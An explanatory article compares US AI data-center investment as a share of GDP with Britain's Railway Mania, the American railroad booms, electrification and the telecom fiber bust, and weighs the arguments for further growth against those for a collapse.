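# Comparing AI investment with railway mania, electrification and the telecom bust

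## How the size of each boom is measured

Since 2025 economists, investors and journalists have compared spending on data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) with the railway, electric power and fiber-optic booms of the past two centuries. Data centers are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Most of these comparisons measure investment as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, because a dollar in 1870 bought far more than it does now and the economy was far smaller. In a widely quoted comparison from July 2025, *Honey, AI Capex is Eating the Economy*, the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky (2025) put AI capital expenditure (capex) at about 1.2% of US GDP, against 1% for telecommunications at its peak and 6% for the railroads of the late 1800s. Capex is spending on assets meant to last more than a year, such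 as buildings, chips, track or cable. These figures come from the Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox, who quoted them in an October 2025 article that Advisor Perspectives republished.

People have drawn opposite lessons from numbers like these. Some argue that if railroads reached 6%, AI investment could grow fivefold before matching them. Others see growth toward 6% as increasingly risky because the railroad boom ended in a crash.

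Comparisons with AI investment often cite four earlier booms. In Britain's Railway Mania of the middle and late 1840s, private companies, each with its own act of Parliament, laid several thousand miles of track between towns.

The American railroad boom came in waves between the end of the Civil War in 1865 and the early 1890s. Ahamed (2026) reports in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* that the network grew from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872.

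Electrification in the United States covers roughly 1905 to 1925. Utilities built power stations and ran lines from them to factories, streets and homes.

The fiber boom lasted from about 1996 into the early 2000s. Telecommunications companies buried optical cable because they expected internet traffic to fill it.

### Where the 6% for railroads comes from

Fox recalculated the railroad figure by dividing yearly railroad capex from Melville Ulmer's *Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities* (1960) by GDP estimates from MeasuringWorth, a website that maintains long-run economic series. By this measure, railroad capex approached 6% of GDP near the start of the 1870s, averaged 2.4% over the 1870s and 1880s, and fell to 0.3% in the depression that followed the financial crisis of 1893.

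Kedrosky's 6% matches the highest point on that line. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025), in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, also gives 6% as the railroad peak. Ahamed's peak is lower: $400 million a year in the early 1870s, or nearly 5% of GDP. That implies an economy of a little over $8 billion, in which a 6% share would be about $490 million of construction a year. The two peaks are therefore about $90 million a year apart, unless they are based on different GDP estimates. The sources hardly differ on the average, which Ahamed puts at roughly 2.5% for the 1870s and 1880s.

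The two-decade average is more trustworthy than the 6% figure, which covers a single year. Ulmer sampled 19th-century railroad company records only every third year, on average, because transcribing them was expensive. He estimated the years in between from changes in the miles of track in operation. He conceded that track mileage was a poor guide to spending, partly because companies pay for a line well before they finish it. Errors of that kind largely cancel out over two decades, but not in a single year.

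The comparison with AI depends heavily on which railroad figure is used. Kedrosky's 1.2% for AI is one fifth of the railroad peak, half of the railroad average, and four times what railroads were spending in the trough of the 1890s. Tunguz calculated that AI infrastructure would need $2.1 trillion a year to match the railroads' 6% peak, and projected $983 billion by 2030, less than half of that. Had he used the 2.4% average, the target would have been about $840 billion, and his projection would have exceeded it.

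### Peak, average, cumulative and rise

The peak share is investment as a share of GDP in the highest year of a boom. The average share is the mean yearly share over the whole boom, so it depends on which years an author includes. Including a few quiet years at either end lowers the average. The cumulative share is several years of investment added together and divided by one year's GDP. A boom that takes 2% of GDP every year for five years has a peak and average share of 2%, but a cumulative share of about 10%.

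Cumulative figures can therefore look alarming beside yearly ones. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, projects $8.2 trillion of US data center investment over eight years. The paper puts this at 2.8% of GDP a year, assuming GDP grows 5% annually. The full $8.2 trillion is about a quarter of current GDP.

The asset manager Vanguard instead charts how many percentage points of GDP each kind of investment gained after its boom began, leaving out the starting level. AI had gained about 1.1 points between its third and fourth years. Railroads and postwar car manufacturing each peaked at a gain of around 1.3 points near the fifth year, telecoms near 1.2, and oil and gas slightly above 1.2. On this chart AI has almost caught up with the railroads, though by Kedrosky's measure it had come only a fifth of the way in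 mid-2025. Part of the difference comes from a year or so of rapid growth, and the rest from the method. An industry that already invests heavily when a new wave starts can reach a very high share of GDP while gaining only a point or so. The chart is therefore a poor way to compare how big booms were, though it is a good way to compare how fast they accelerated.

Writers who confuse these measures make large mistakes. Kedrosky wrote that AI capex was "around 20% of the peak spending on railroads" as a percentage of GDP, which is 1.2 divided by 6. The technology site Wccftech misread this in *AI CapEx Might Equal ~2 Percent Of US GDP In 2025* (2025), saying that railroad spending had peaked at about 20% of US GDP and that AI had plenty of room to grow. The 20% figure is more than three times the highest in Fox's series and about eight times the average.

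The same article also has a problem with its AI figure. It reconstructs the 2% in its title from the data center sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which were running at $156 billion a year. Assuming that Nvidia receives half of all AI capex, the total is $312 billion. A "multiplier", which allows for the further economic activity that each dollar of investment sets off, doubles this to $624 billion, or 2.08% of a $30 trillion economy. Without the multiplier, the share is 1.04%. The railroads' 6% includes no multiplier, so only the 1.04% is comparable with it. Kedrosky had credited the 2% to another analyst and mentioned the multiplier. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Spending on AI data centers is so massive*, later reported the 2% for Fortune as Kedrosky's own estimate of data center spending and did not mention the multiplier.

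A Columbia Business School summary of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper wrongly describes his projected 2.8% average as "larger than the railroad boom at its peak." In the paper, he compares it with a railroad average of 2.4%, and the railroad peak was around twice his projection.

### Averages for five booms, in two versions

Van Nieuwerburgh's draft of March 2026 puts several American booms on one scale. He presented a revised version at a Brookings Institution conference in September and issued a working paper of the same title through the National Bureau of Economic Research in October. The revised averages below come from his Brookings interview, which the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published in translation, with a report by Xu (许), in *史上最大投资潮* ("The largest investment wave in history").

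| US boom | March 2026 draft | Revised figures, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | not given | 0.66% |
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.2% (1870–1890) |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 1.1% (1950s) |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.1% |

The railroad figure hardly changes, and the different starting year may explain the difference. The highway figure also covers different dates. Electrification's average falls by more than half, while telecom's rises by more than a third. In the March figures electrification was the bigger boom, but in the figures from six months later telecom was more than twice its size. A different choice of what to count could explain this more easily than a shift of a few years in the dates. Electrification might mean only power stations and lines, or it might include the motors and wiring that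 customers bought. Telecom might mean only cable, or it might include all the equipment attached to it.

In the interview, Van Nieuwerburgh warned that the historical estimates do not all use the same basis. He added that railroad investment exceeded 4% of GDP in some years, and that the data leave out locomotives and cars, so the railroad average is probably a little low. His AI figures, however, include computers, which make up about two thirds of the cost of a new AI campus in his March draft, with buildings and power supply making up the rest. Counting the computers but not the trains makes the AI boom look larger relative to the railroad boom, by an amount that nobody has yet worked out.

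Railroads are the largest of the earlier booms in both versions. Arguments that depend on whether AI has passed electrification or telecom are less well supported.

Kedrosky's telecom figure is also uncertain, because it is not clear which year the 1% describes. Fox dates the peak to 2020, and Lichtenberg also mentions a 2020 telecom boom built on 5G and fiber, but Lichtenberg quotes Kedrosky as saying that AI had passed the "decades-ago peak in telecom spending during the dotcom bubble". Broader categories give far bigger numbers for the dotcom period. Fox found that private investment in all information-processing equipment and software reached 4.6% of GDP in the last quarter of 2000, and Ahamed reports that IT investment rose from 3% to nearly 5% between 1995 and 2000. These figures include spending by all kinds of companies on computers and software, not just phone companies' spending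 on cable. They are much larger than the figure for AI in 2025, but the fair comparison is with a similarly broad category, which stood at 4.4% in the second quarter of 2025 and mostly had little to do with AI.

### Why current AI figures run from 0.8% to 3%

Estimates of AI investment in 2026 as a share of US GDP differ by a factor of almost four. The lowest is from the research group Epoch AI, where Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, put AI infrastructure at about 0.8% in the first quarter. Most other published figures are close to 2%. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gave $670 billion, or about 2% of GDP, for the biggest American technology companies. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs economists put AI investment at about $600 billion, also about 2%. Roeloffs (2026), in *AI Investment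 Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*, reported the same share from the research firm TS Lombard. Ahamed counts the five big spenders plus OpenAI, Anthropic and other start-ups, and estimates $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2% to 3%.

Ahamed's five big spenders (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) are the "hyperscalers", the largest owners of cloud data centers. The blog post *Portents Of Doom* (2026) quotes a figure of nearly $32 trillion a year for US GDP in early 2026. Carnegie's $670 billion is about 2.1% of that.

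Much of the gap between 2.1% and 0.8% comes from whether spending abroad is counted. Hyperscalers report worldwide capex, and people divide it by US GDP. Epoch AI excludes anything built abroad, even by an American company. For network equipment, it assumes that about 70% of spending is in the United States, in line with where hyperscalers build. Applying that proportion to Carnegie's $670 billion lowers the share of GDP from 2.1% to about 1.5%.

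Some hyperscaler capex also goes to things other than AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, gives the example of Amazon, consistently the largest spender, which puts a considerable share of its capex into warehouses and deliveries. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the gross value of Amazon's property and equipment. That figure covers assets accumulated over the years, so the share in new spending may well be higher. Hyperscaler capex also includes land, which official investment statistics leave out because it isn't produced.

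Companies bought servers long before the current boom, so Epoch AI tries to subtract a baseline of ordinary purchases. It takes the official figure for business investment in computers and related equipment, extends the 2015–2022 trend to the present, and attributes everything above that trend to AI. It then adds Census Bureau figures for data center construction and its own estimate for networking gear. All computing infrastructure came to about 1.5% of GDP in early 2026, and the 0.8% attributed to AI is the difference between that and the 2015–2022 average of 0.7%.

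Subtracting foreign spending and then the old baseline from Carnegie's 2.1% brings it close to Epoch AI's 1.5%. This match slightly overstates how well the estimates agree, because Epoch AI's figure includes ordinary office computers and the company figures include warehouses, so the errors partly cancel.

The baseline method misses some AI spending if companies are buying fewer ordinary computers to pay for AI, because the trend line is then too high. If companies are buying more ordinary computers than the trend predicts, the method counts the extra ones, such as office laptops, as AI spending. Soto and colleagues expect estimates of this kind to become less reliable as more time passes after 2022 and other trends accumulate in the data.

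Unlike most of these corrections, accounting for leasing raises the estimate of investment. When a hyperscaler rents a data center from a developer, the cost of the building appears in the developer's accounts, not in the hyperscaler's capex. Headline company totals could therefore increasingly understate the buildout as a whole, even as they overstate its American and AI-related parts.

TS Lombard's 2% is harder to bring into line with Epoch AI. It refers to the United States, which the firm expects to account for more than 80% of $800 billion worldwide, so foreign spending cannot explain the difference. The forecast is for the full year, during which spending has been climbing, while Epoch AI measured the first quarter. It also covers AI and data center infrastructure as a whole, with no sign of a subtracted baseline. (The article likens the buildout to the "Railway Mania" of the Gilded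 Age. The Gilded Age was American, and the name belongs to the British boom of the 1840s.)

### Imports and the official statistics

Most of the American figures rest on data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP. How the BEA treats imports matters because much AI hardware comes from abroad. Jens Nordvig of the research firm Exante Data put AI data center spending at 0.3% of GDP in 2023 and 1.3% in 2025, but official investment in information technology rose by only 0.4% of GDP over the same period. In 2025, Fox concluded that this was mainly because the BEA's investment numbers exclude imported technology.

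The BEA states in its handbook chapter *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) that it counts spending on equipment and software in the United States whether the goods are domestic or imported. It excludes American companies' spending on structures in other countries. The subtraction Fox had in mind comes later in the calculation. As the BEA explains in *Net Exports of Goods and Services* (2022), an imported product first counts in full as investment or consumption, and a separate negative entry for imports then removes it from GDP. A $10 million rack of imported servers therefore raises investment by $10 million and leaves GDP unchanged.

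Fox therefore counts some equipment twice when he tries to close the gap by adding the rise in net technology imports, almost half a percent of GDP. Another possible explanation for the gap, which Fox himself suggested, is that AI may be displacing other technology purchases. His series also covers only equipment and software, so it misses data center construction. And the official data may be too low. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that the BEA undermeasures investment in IT equipment, and that AI investment added 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2025, not the 0.4 that official data imply.

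Goldman Sachs economists made a related complaint in September 2025, quoted in Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*. They argued that the BEA treats semiconductors as intermediate inputs, which count toward GDP only when someone sells the finished product that contains them. They estimated that AI had added about $160 billion to real activity since 2022, of which official statistics had captured only $45 billion. However, this rule alone should not exclude AI chips from GDP, because a server that a data center owner buys to use for several years is a finished product under the BEA's definitions, and its price includes the chips.

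The figure of 2% of GDP for AI investment counts all the equipment companies installed, including imports. AI's contribution to GDP growth must exclude imports, because GDP measures only what the country itself produces. Federal Reserve economists estimated that in late 2025 AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and only 0.14 after, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh's draft attributes essentially all US growth in the last quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller estimate.

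A comparison with the railroads doesn't need an adjustment for imports. Ulmer's series measures gross capital spending by American railroads, with no baseline subtracted and no multiplier added. The nearest AI equivalent is total spending on computing infrastructure inside the United States, which in 2026 is between Epoch AI's figure of 1.5% and TS Lombard's 2%. That is a quarter to a third of the railroads' highest year, and roughly 60% to 80% of their average over the 1870s and 1880s.

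## The case that AI investment can grow much larger

People who expect AI investment to keep growing point out that countries have spent several percent of GDP a year on a single technology before. AI investment in 2026 is about 2% of GDP by most estimates, so it could double or triple without exceeding the share Britain once spent on railways. This argument concerns how much a country can spend, not whether the spending will be profitable.

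Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument in June 2024 in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He estimated worldwide AI investment at $150 billion for 2024 and expected it to roughly double every year, reaching $500 billion in 2026, about $1 trillion (3% of US GDP) in 2027, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030.

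So far his forecast has been too low, if anything. The economists Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the five hyperscalers' capex at $755 billion for 2026 and estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027, or 3.4% of US GDP. (Both figures include spending abroad and some spending unrelated to AI.)

Aschenbrenner looked for precedents to show that investing $1 trillion a year in AI was not outlandish. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each peaked at only 0.4% of GDP, too little to help his case much. But he wrote that private investment in British railways between 1841 and 1850 totaled about 40% of British GDP, equivalent to some $11 trillion in the United States over a decade.

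That 40% is a cumulative share, so it amounts to about 4% a year. Yearly figures from the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko add up to slightly less, about £180 million over the ten years, for an average share of 3.4%. The British precedent therefore supports spending of around $1 trillion a year in today's United States, but not $8 trillion, which is a quarter of current US GDP. Aschenbrenner also mentioned that China has invested more than 40% of its GDP for two decades, but that figure covers all investment, including housing, roads and factories.

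### Railway Mania

Britain had an earlier railway boom in the 1830s. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts railway investment at about 2% of GDP in 1838 and 1839, which is close to AI's share now. Shareholders then complained about poor returns for several years. By 1843 dividends had improved, trunk lines joined most of England's major cities, and the newly founded Economist remarked that most of the great lines were finished. In 1847 Britain was spending more than three times as large a share of GDP on railways as it had in the 1830s.

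Each new railway line needed an act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Promoters had to submit their plans by the end of November for the following year's session. Construction usually began about a year after approval and took several years. Approvals therefore rose and fell well before spending did, as Odlyzko's figures show.

| Year | Miles approved | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Miles open |
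|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8m | 1.0% | 2,044 |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0m | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1m | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0m | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9m | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1m | 5.7% | 5,345 |
| 1849 | not given | £24.8m | 4.2% | 6,032 |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1m | 2.5% | 6,621 |

*Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites an older estimate from the historian B. R. Mitchell that puts the 1847 peak at 6.7%. Both figures are above the peak for American railroads, estimated at between nearly 5% and 6%. Odlyzko's figures put railways at half of all British investment in 1847. Wachter and Wachter forecast a comparable share for AI of about 14% of US private fixed investment in 2026.

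Investors could commit to so much railway construction because they paid for very little of it at first. They bought part-paid shares, which Campbell (2010) describes in *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*. A buyer put down a deposit, on average less than 10% of the full price, and promised to pay the rest in instalments when the company "called" for it. At the peak, almost 200 new railways had listed their shares in London, but the money they had collected would have built only about 20 of them.

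Part-paid shares also magnified gains and losses. Suppose an investor has paid £10 toward a £100 share. If a fully paid share rises to £110, the investor's stake doubles to £20. If a fully paid share falls to £90, the stake is worth nothing, and the company can still demand the other £90. On average, people who subscribed to new railway shares could have doubled their money by selling on the first day of trading.

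Railway share prices peaked in July 1845, and Odlyzko's index then fell 64% by October 1849, from 167.9 to 60.5. Yet Parliament approved its largest batch of new lines a year after the peak, and railway spending more than tripled between 1845 and 1847.

### Why construction outlasted the share prices

Investors had promised in 1845 much of the money that railway companies spent in 1847. Campbell found that the market priced part-paid shares largely as binding contracts, although some holders defaulted when the shares were no longer worth the remaining instalments. As construction spending grew, the companies called in more instalments, and shareholders' need to find the cash helped push share prices down.

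Shareholders also kept investing because a railway that stopped short of the next town earned almost nothing. Even those who had lost their enthusiasm preferred to finish a line and collect a small return. In 1850, when the stock market was near its lowest point of the decade, railway investment was still higher than in any year before 1845.

Established companies also had to worry about rivals. Campbell and Turner compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the railways might have been better off if none had expanded, but each did better by expanding if the others were going to. They used timetables to check whether passengers could bypass each stretch of track by another route. The share of stretches with no alternative fell from 67% in 1843 to 29% in 1850.

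The experience of the 1830s encouraged investors to wait, because shares had also fallen during construction then and had recovered once the lines opened. Many people blamed the new decline on the calls on shareholders for capital and expected prices to rebound when these stopped. Even the financial panic of autumn 1847 did little to slow construction. In October 1848, several leading companies finally announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned building.

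This suggests that a fall in technology shares need not end the AI boom at once. The hyperscalers have no part-paid shares on which they can demand further payments, but they have made long commitments of their own. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's commitments on leases it had signed but not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with some leases starting as late as its 2031 fiscal year.

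### What the railway investors got

Odlyzko attributes the shareholders' losses to several compounding errors. The official forecasts had promised a profit of only about 7% on capital. Construction then cost about 50% more than planned, revenues came in 30% to 40% below forecast, and running the trains used up half of those revenues instead of the 40% promoters had expected. Together, these errors reduce the 7% return to roughly 2.5%. The industry's accounts for 1850 show a similar return of 2.6%, based on revenues of £12.7 million, running costs of about half that, and £246 million of invested capital.

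The location of the new track was part of the trouble. Campbell and Turner found that districts that gained their first station between 1843 and 1850 had much smaller populations than those that already had one.

Railways nevertheless became about as important as the enthusiasts had hoped, but half a century later than they expected. Odlyzko calculates that investors were implicitly counting on £60 million of yearly revenue by about 1850, but revenue in 1852 was £15 million. By 1905 it was £109 million, or 6% of GDP. The network eventually reached about 24,000 miles, within the range that Mania investors had imagined building by 1851.

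Historians disagree about how foolish the railway investors were. Odlyzko thinks that by mid-1846 published information and ordinary arithmetic were enough to show that the lines could not pay as hoped. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, argues that investors forecast dividends well over the short term but not over longer periods. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found very few naive investors in the records. Railway insiders invested a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. Their results are a reason to be cautious about treating the hyperscalers' willingness to spend as evidence that the spending will pay off.

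### A projection of 3.63% of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 draft projects that AI investment will take a larger share of GDP than any earlier American infrastructure boom did on average. A typical 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. He estimates that companies will complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, which would cost $7.5 trillion at that rate.

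His total for 2025–2032 is $10.3 trillion, and the other $2.8 trillion goes to projects that will still be unfinished in 2032. He expects these projects to add another 118 gigawatts, at a full cost of $4.8 trillion. This implies that companies would spend nearly 60% of that cost before the end of 2032.

Spread over eight years, $10.3 trillion is about $1.3 trillion a year. If US GDP starts at $30.5 trillion in 2025 and grows a little over 4% a year, it totals about $284 trillion over the same eight years, and $10.3 trillion is 3.63% of that. The share depends little on the growth rate. It would be 3.9% with growth of 2% a year, 3.5% with 5%, and 3.3% with 7%.

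The number of gigawatts matters much more. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft had 200 gigawatts at the same cost per gigawatt, for a total of $8.2 trillion and a share of 2.8%. Between March and September, the capacity due by 2032 fell, and the total rose only because he added spending on later projects.

The 3.63% is an extrapolation from plans. The March draft drew its 200 gigawatts from announced and planned developments, when the country had about 50 gigawatts in operation and 36 under construction. Such plans resemble Parliament's railway approvals, which covered about 9,800 miles from 1844 to 1848, while the network grew by only about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852. If AI developers spend the same fraction of what Van Nieuwerburgh projects, the average share will be about 2%, below that of the American railroads.

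Electricity could limit the buildout even if funding does not. Running continuously, 183 gigawatts of data centers would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, more than a third of US generation when Aschenbrenner was writing. He thought power was probably the biggest constraint on supply, but that natural gas could overcome it. He estimated that 100 gigawatts would take about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. Funding is also becoming tighter. Van Nieuwerburgh expects hyperscaler capex to exceed operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, which is why more of the borrowing is now off the companies' balance sheets.

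### Electrification and late returns

Optimists also cite electrification, mainly to explain why large returns from AI have yet to appear. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David gave the standard account of this delay in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*.

David attributes this to how factories worked. A steam engine drove one long rotating shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to every machine. Factories had several floors so that the machines could stand close to the shaft. The first owners to switch to electricity often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel and changed little else.

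The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order that materials moved through them, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design the new factories. On this account, disappointing productivity figures in the first years of a general-purpose technology do not prove that it has failed.

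Some of the companies that financed electrification did not survive to benefit from it. In the 1920s promoters stacked utility holding companies in layers, each owning shares in the one below and borrowing against them. A small investment at the top could control many power companies, but every layer needed dividends from below to pay its interest. In the Depression those dividends shrank and many of the holding companies failed. The best known was Samuel Insull's group, which collapsed in 1932. The power stations kept running under new owners, and Americans kept increasing their use of electricity.

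All this is good evidence that investment in a useful technology can continue for decades, through disappointing results and bankruptcies, but it gives little reason to think that AI investment can rise much further as a share of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh's two estimates for electrification average 1.1% and 0.5% of GDP, and AI is already above both. Of the earlier booms compared here, only the railways reached the shares that the optimists have in mind.

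### From one country to the world

Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63% is a share of US GDP, as Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* specifies. The United States produces about 26% of world output, roughly $30.5 trillion out of $117 trillion, so the same spending is a little under 1% of world output. This makes the projection easier to believe in one respect, because American data centers can serve customers everywhere and foreign investors can help pay for them.

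The conversion gives less support to Aschenbrenner's later figures, which are for the whole world. His $8 trillion for 2030 is about 7% of current world output, close to the share of GDP that Britain put into railways in 1847. But a single country can hire workers, buy materials and borrow savings from abroad when its own run short, which the world as a whole cannot do. Britain's railway spending is therefore weak evidence that the world could invest a similar share of its output in AI.

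### If AI can replace most labor

Aschenbrenner would answer that AI may be worth far more than railways were. White-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year worldwide, so he argued that AI able to do even a fraction of their work would pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. He also expected such AI to avoid the long delay that David described, because companies could take it on much as they would a new colleague, without redesigning their work around it. If AI made economic growth much faster, he thought investment of more than $10 trillion a year would become plausible.

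The logic is sound if the premise is true, and AI has advanced quickly enough to take the premise seriously. Wachter and Wachter try to test it by calculating how productive AI would have to become for the capex expected in 2027 to break even. They find that the AI sector's productivity would have to jump 2.7-fold. This would add 5 to 58 percentage points in total to US GDP growth by 2030, depending on how many further jumps follow.

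Inferring future revenue from current investment assumes that companies are investing sensibly. Applied to British railways in 1847, this method would have implied revenues of around £60 million, four times what the railways earned five years later.

The earlier booms are also weak evidence about a technology that replaces workers. In the 1830s and 1840s, both supporters and opponents of railways expected them to reduce the demand for horses. Odlyzko notes that demand rose instead, because more passengers and goods had to get to and from the station. If AI raises the demand for human work in the same way, the railway shares may be a fair guide to how much investment it can support, but there is no earlier case to compare it with if it replaces most human work.

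## The case that the boom will end in a collapse

Most people who expect the AI boom to collapse accept that the technology is useful. In their account, investors fund more data centers than customers will pay for at prices that cover the cost. When lenders notice, credit becomes scarce or expensive, and companies that need new loans to keep building have to stop. Spending can then fall by half in two years even while more people use the technology. *What history can teach us about AI frenzy*, by the economist Paul Krugman (2025), describes an earlier boom in which enthusiasts were right about the technology's potential but the companies at the cutting edge did not earn the profits investors expected.

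A few critics go further. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, Storm (2025) predicts that the data center bubble will pop, arguing that building ever-larger models cannot produce superintelligence. This argument has weakened because AI has improved a great deal in the year since. The argument that companies are building too many data centers doesn't depend on whether larger models can produce superintelligence.

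Kedrosky's 2025 figures did much to popularize the railroad comparison. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (2026), he writes that canals, railroads, electrification and fiber usually attracted more capital than anyone could justify and caused huge losses, though the assets were often useful in the long run. He traces most Western bubbles to one or more of four forces: credit, government, real estate and technology. The housing bubble before 2008, for example, combined government support for home ownership with new ways of lending. He thinks the AI boom has all four, and that perhaps only the railroads compare.

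Kedrosky expects events to move faster with all four forces at work. Lenders, officials, developers and engineers can each act sensibly in their own field and still produce a result that none of them foresaw. He also calls failure "over-specified", meaning that trouble could start in any of the four areas, so people who watch only one will probably miss where it starts. He admits that he underestimated how closely the boom would become tied to government, and he considers those ties a source of fragility.

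Kedrosky's classification is loose, however. He attributes the fiber boom to technology and real estate alone, but telecom companies also borrowed about $1 trillion, and many of them entered the market after Congress deregulated it in 1996. If the borrowing and deregulation count, the fiber boom had all four forces too. That would make AI less unusual than he suggests but no safer, since the fiber boom ended in a crash.

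### The railroad crash of 1873

Ahamed describes how a shortage of credit ended the first big American railroad boom. The network doubled in the seven years after the Civil War. Because the stock market was still small, railroad companies raised more than three quarters of the money by selling bonds. A company can skip a dividend in a bad year, but skipping a bond payment may bankrupt it. Many new lines duplicated existing ones or ran through thinly populated parts of the Midwest. Only about 100 of the country's 350 railroad companies paid dividends in the fall of 1872.

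American railroads had long relied on European investors. War broke out between France and Prussia in 1870, and two years of turmoil in European markets reduced demand for American securities. Political scandals were also damaging the railroads' reputation. The Rothschilds, who ran the world's largest bank, would underwrite railroad bonds only with a US government guarantee, which Congress would never have approved. EconoFact also traces the crash to companies offering more railroad bonds than investors wanted.

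Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. Ahamed estimates that this is equivalent to more than $1 trillion today, relative to the size of the world economy. By the beginning of 1873 Cooke had raised only $14 million, and the company had laid less than a third of the track. Unwilling to give up, he put his own bank's money into the railroad. Depositors could withdraw that money at any time, but the railroad would take years to earn anything.

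On September 18, 1873, the largest New York banks stopped lending to Cooke's bank, and it closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Investors began to doubt railroads in general and sold off railroad bonds. Within two years, a third of all American railroad bonds were no longer paying interest, and construction of new lines had stopped.

Many railroad bonds did badly after the crash of 1873, which Ahamed estimates set the network back by half a decade. Building then recovered strongly, with further booms in 1881 and 1893. Ahamed puts railroad investment at an average of 2.5% of GDP over the 1870s and 1880s. Even if it had been 5% in every year from 1870 through 1873, it would have averaged about 1.9% over the other sixteen years, including the slump, which is close to AI's share now. Railroad investment stayed low only after the crisis of 1893, when it fell to 0.3%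 of GDP.

Ahamed thinks AI companies have become similarly exposed because they now borrow more and war in the Middle East has unsettled capital markets, much as the Franco-Prussian War did. In June 2026 he thought one of the original AI start-ups could conceivably run out of money.

### How telecom companies built too much fiber

Telecom companies overbuilt partly because they believed internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. It had grown that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly fees brought the public online. Growth then slowed to a doubling about once a year, but people in the industry kept repeating the old rate.

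In the Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen (2002) traced the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. UUNet's chief scientist made the estimate in 1997, and the Commerce Department repeated it in 1998 with WorldCom as its only source. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted capacity as traffic.

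Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that simple arithmetic refutes the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Doubling at that rate multiplies traffic by 16 in a year and by almost 17 million in six years. The American internet backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so it would have carried about 240 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Divided among 500 million users, that is 1.5 million bits per second per user, around the clock. Most users had modems that could manage 28,000 bits per second at best, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

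The World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments*, part of its *World Development Report 2026*, compares this statistic with a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which it describes as showing that demand for AI computing doubled every 3.4 months. But OpenAI measured the computing used in the largest training runs. AI developers choose that amount themselves, so treating it as customer demand repeats UUNet's mistake.

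During the telecom boom, many companies built networks along the same routes. In *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Mark Doms found that the number of firms with nationwide fiber networks rose from four in 1990 to ten in 2000. US fiber routes grew from 143,000 to 320,000 miles between 1996 and 2000. Chicago had about five long-distance carriers in 1990 and twenty by the end of the boom. Doms compares this to a patent race, because each firm hoped to win the market by finishing first. Firms also built large networks because a network that reaches twenty cities is worth more than two that reach ten each.

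Meanwhile, engineers increased each fiber's capacity by sending many signals down it at once, each on a different wavelength of light. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko calculates that from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the miles of long-distance fiber grew fivefold and better equipment raised the capacity of each fiber 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

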